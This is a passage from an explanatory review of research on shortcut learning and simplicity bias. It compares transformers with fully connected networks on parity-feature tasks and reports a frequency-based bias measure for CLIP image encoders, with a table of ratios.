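With 2,400 examples and the fixed budget, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000, it couldn't fit the training set within that budget, but it learned the feature perfectly with ten times as many updates. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. More varied data also slowed the transformer under the scaled budget. On a 22-bit feature, it reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many updates.

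When Paren made the labels noisy, the fully connected network often memorised the errors, while the transformer was more likely to learn the parity. The transformer's accuracy fell more as features grew longer. It was less affected by low predictivity than the fully connected network was, and more affected by low availability.

The two-feature test doesn't show that transformers are more prone to shortcuts. One feature had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and reliability. With enough data, both architectures learned to use the better feature, despite their different general biases. With less data, the transformer was typically slightly better at using the 8-bit feature when the other was unreliable, and the fully connected network was slightly better at using a reliable feature that was hard to learn.

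A larger difference appeared when the data had one strong feature, which was always right, and five shorter ones that were each right 60% of the time. If the short features err independently, a majority vote of all five is right 68% of the time, so they offer a partial solution. When trained on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to use the strong feature once it had ten or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected network improved, but the transformer often did worse.

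The two architectures may therefore have adopted different features in this last test, but Paren reports overall accuracy, not reliance on each feature, so the transformer could have either used the weak features or learned very little. The transformer also had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and the two networks differed in learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Paren therefore presents the results as a comparison of two particular designs, not as a measure of the effect of attention.

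### Simplicity bias in CLIP

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied much larger networks, CLIP's image encoders. They separated images into coarse variations in brightness and colour (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). They gradually blended one frequency band of a second image into the first and measured how much the network's output changed. They defined simplicity bias as sensitivity to low frequencies divided by sensitivity to high ones.

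They also tried to strengthen the bias, by smoothing the ReLU units in two ResNets and reducing the scale of layer normalisation in a vision transformer. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratios were:

| Encoder | Original setting | Strongest bias setting |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.18 | 3.31 |

The transformer had the strongest bias by this measure, with a ratio twice that of ResNet-50. However, the difference between the two ResNets was at least as large, since ResNet-50's ratio was almost three times that of ResNet-101. The ranking of the ResNets also depended on training. Before fine-tuning, the order was reversed, with their sensitivities on CIFAR-10 giving ratios of about 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 1.12 for ResNet-101.

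Chang and colleagues found that a stronger bias improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set, from 90.7% to 92.1% for ResNet-50. But it generally made the networks more vulnerable to attacks that use a network's gradients to find small, harmful changes to an image. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, they conclude from an average of scores on familiar and shifted images that the ResNets benefit from a stronger bias and the transformer from a weaker one. On the shifted images alone, where a shortcut would be more likely to fail, the transformer's score rose from 24.7 to 26.6 whether they strengthened or weakened the bias.

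None of these experiments made two label-predicting features compete, so they show a change in sensitivity but not in the choice of shortcut. Frequency here describes how fine the detail in an image is, whereas *Neural Redshift* uses it to describe how rapidly a network's output changes between inputs. A network's response to either coarse or fine detail can be simple or complicated. A preference for coarse variation also wouldn't reveal which feature a network uses in Waterbirds, since both the colour of a lake and the overall outline of a bird are visible at low frequencies.
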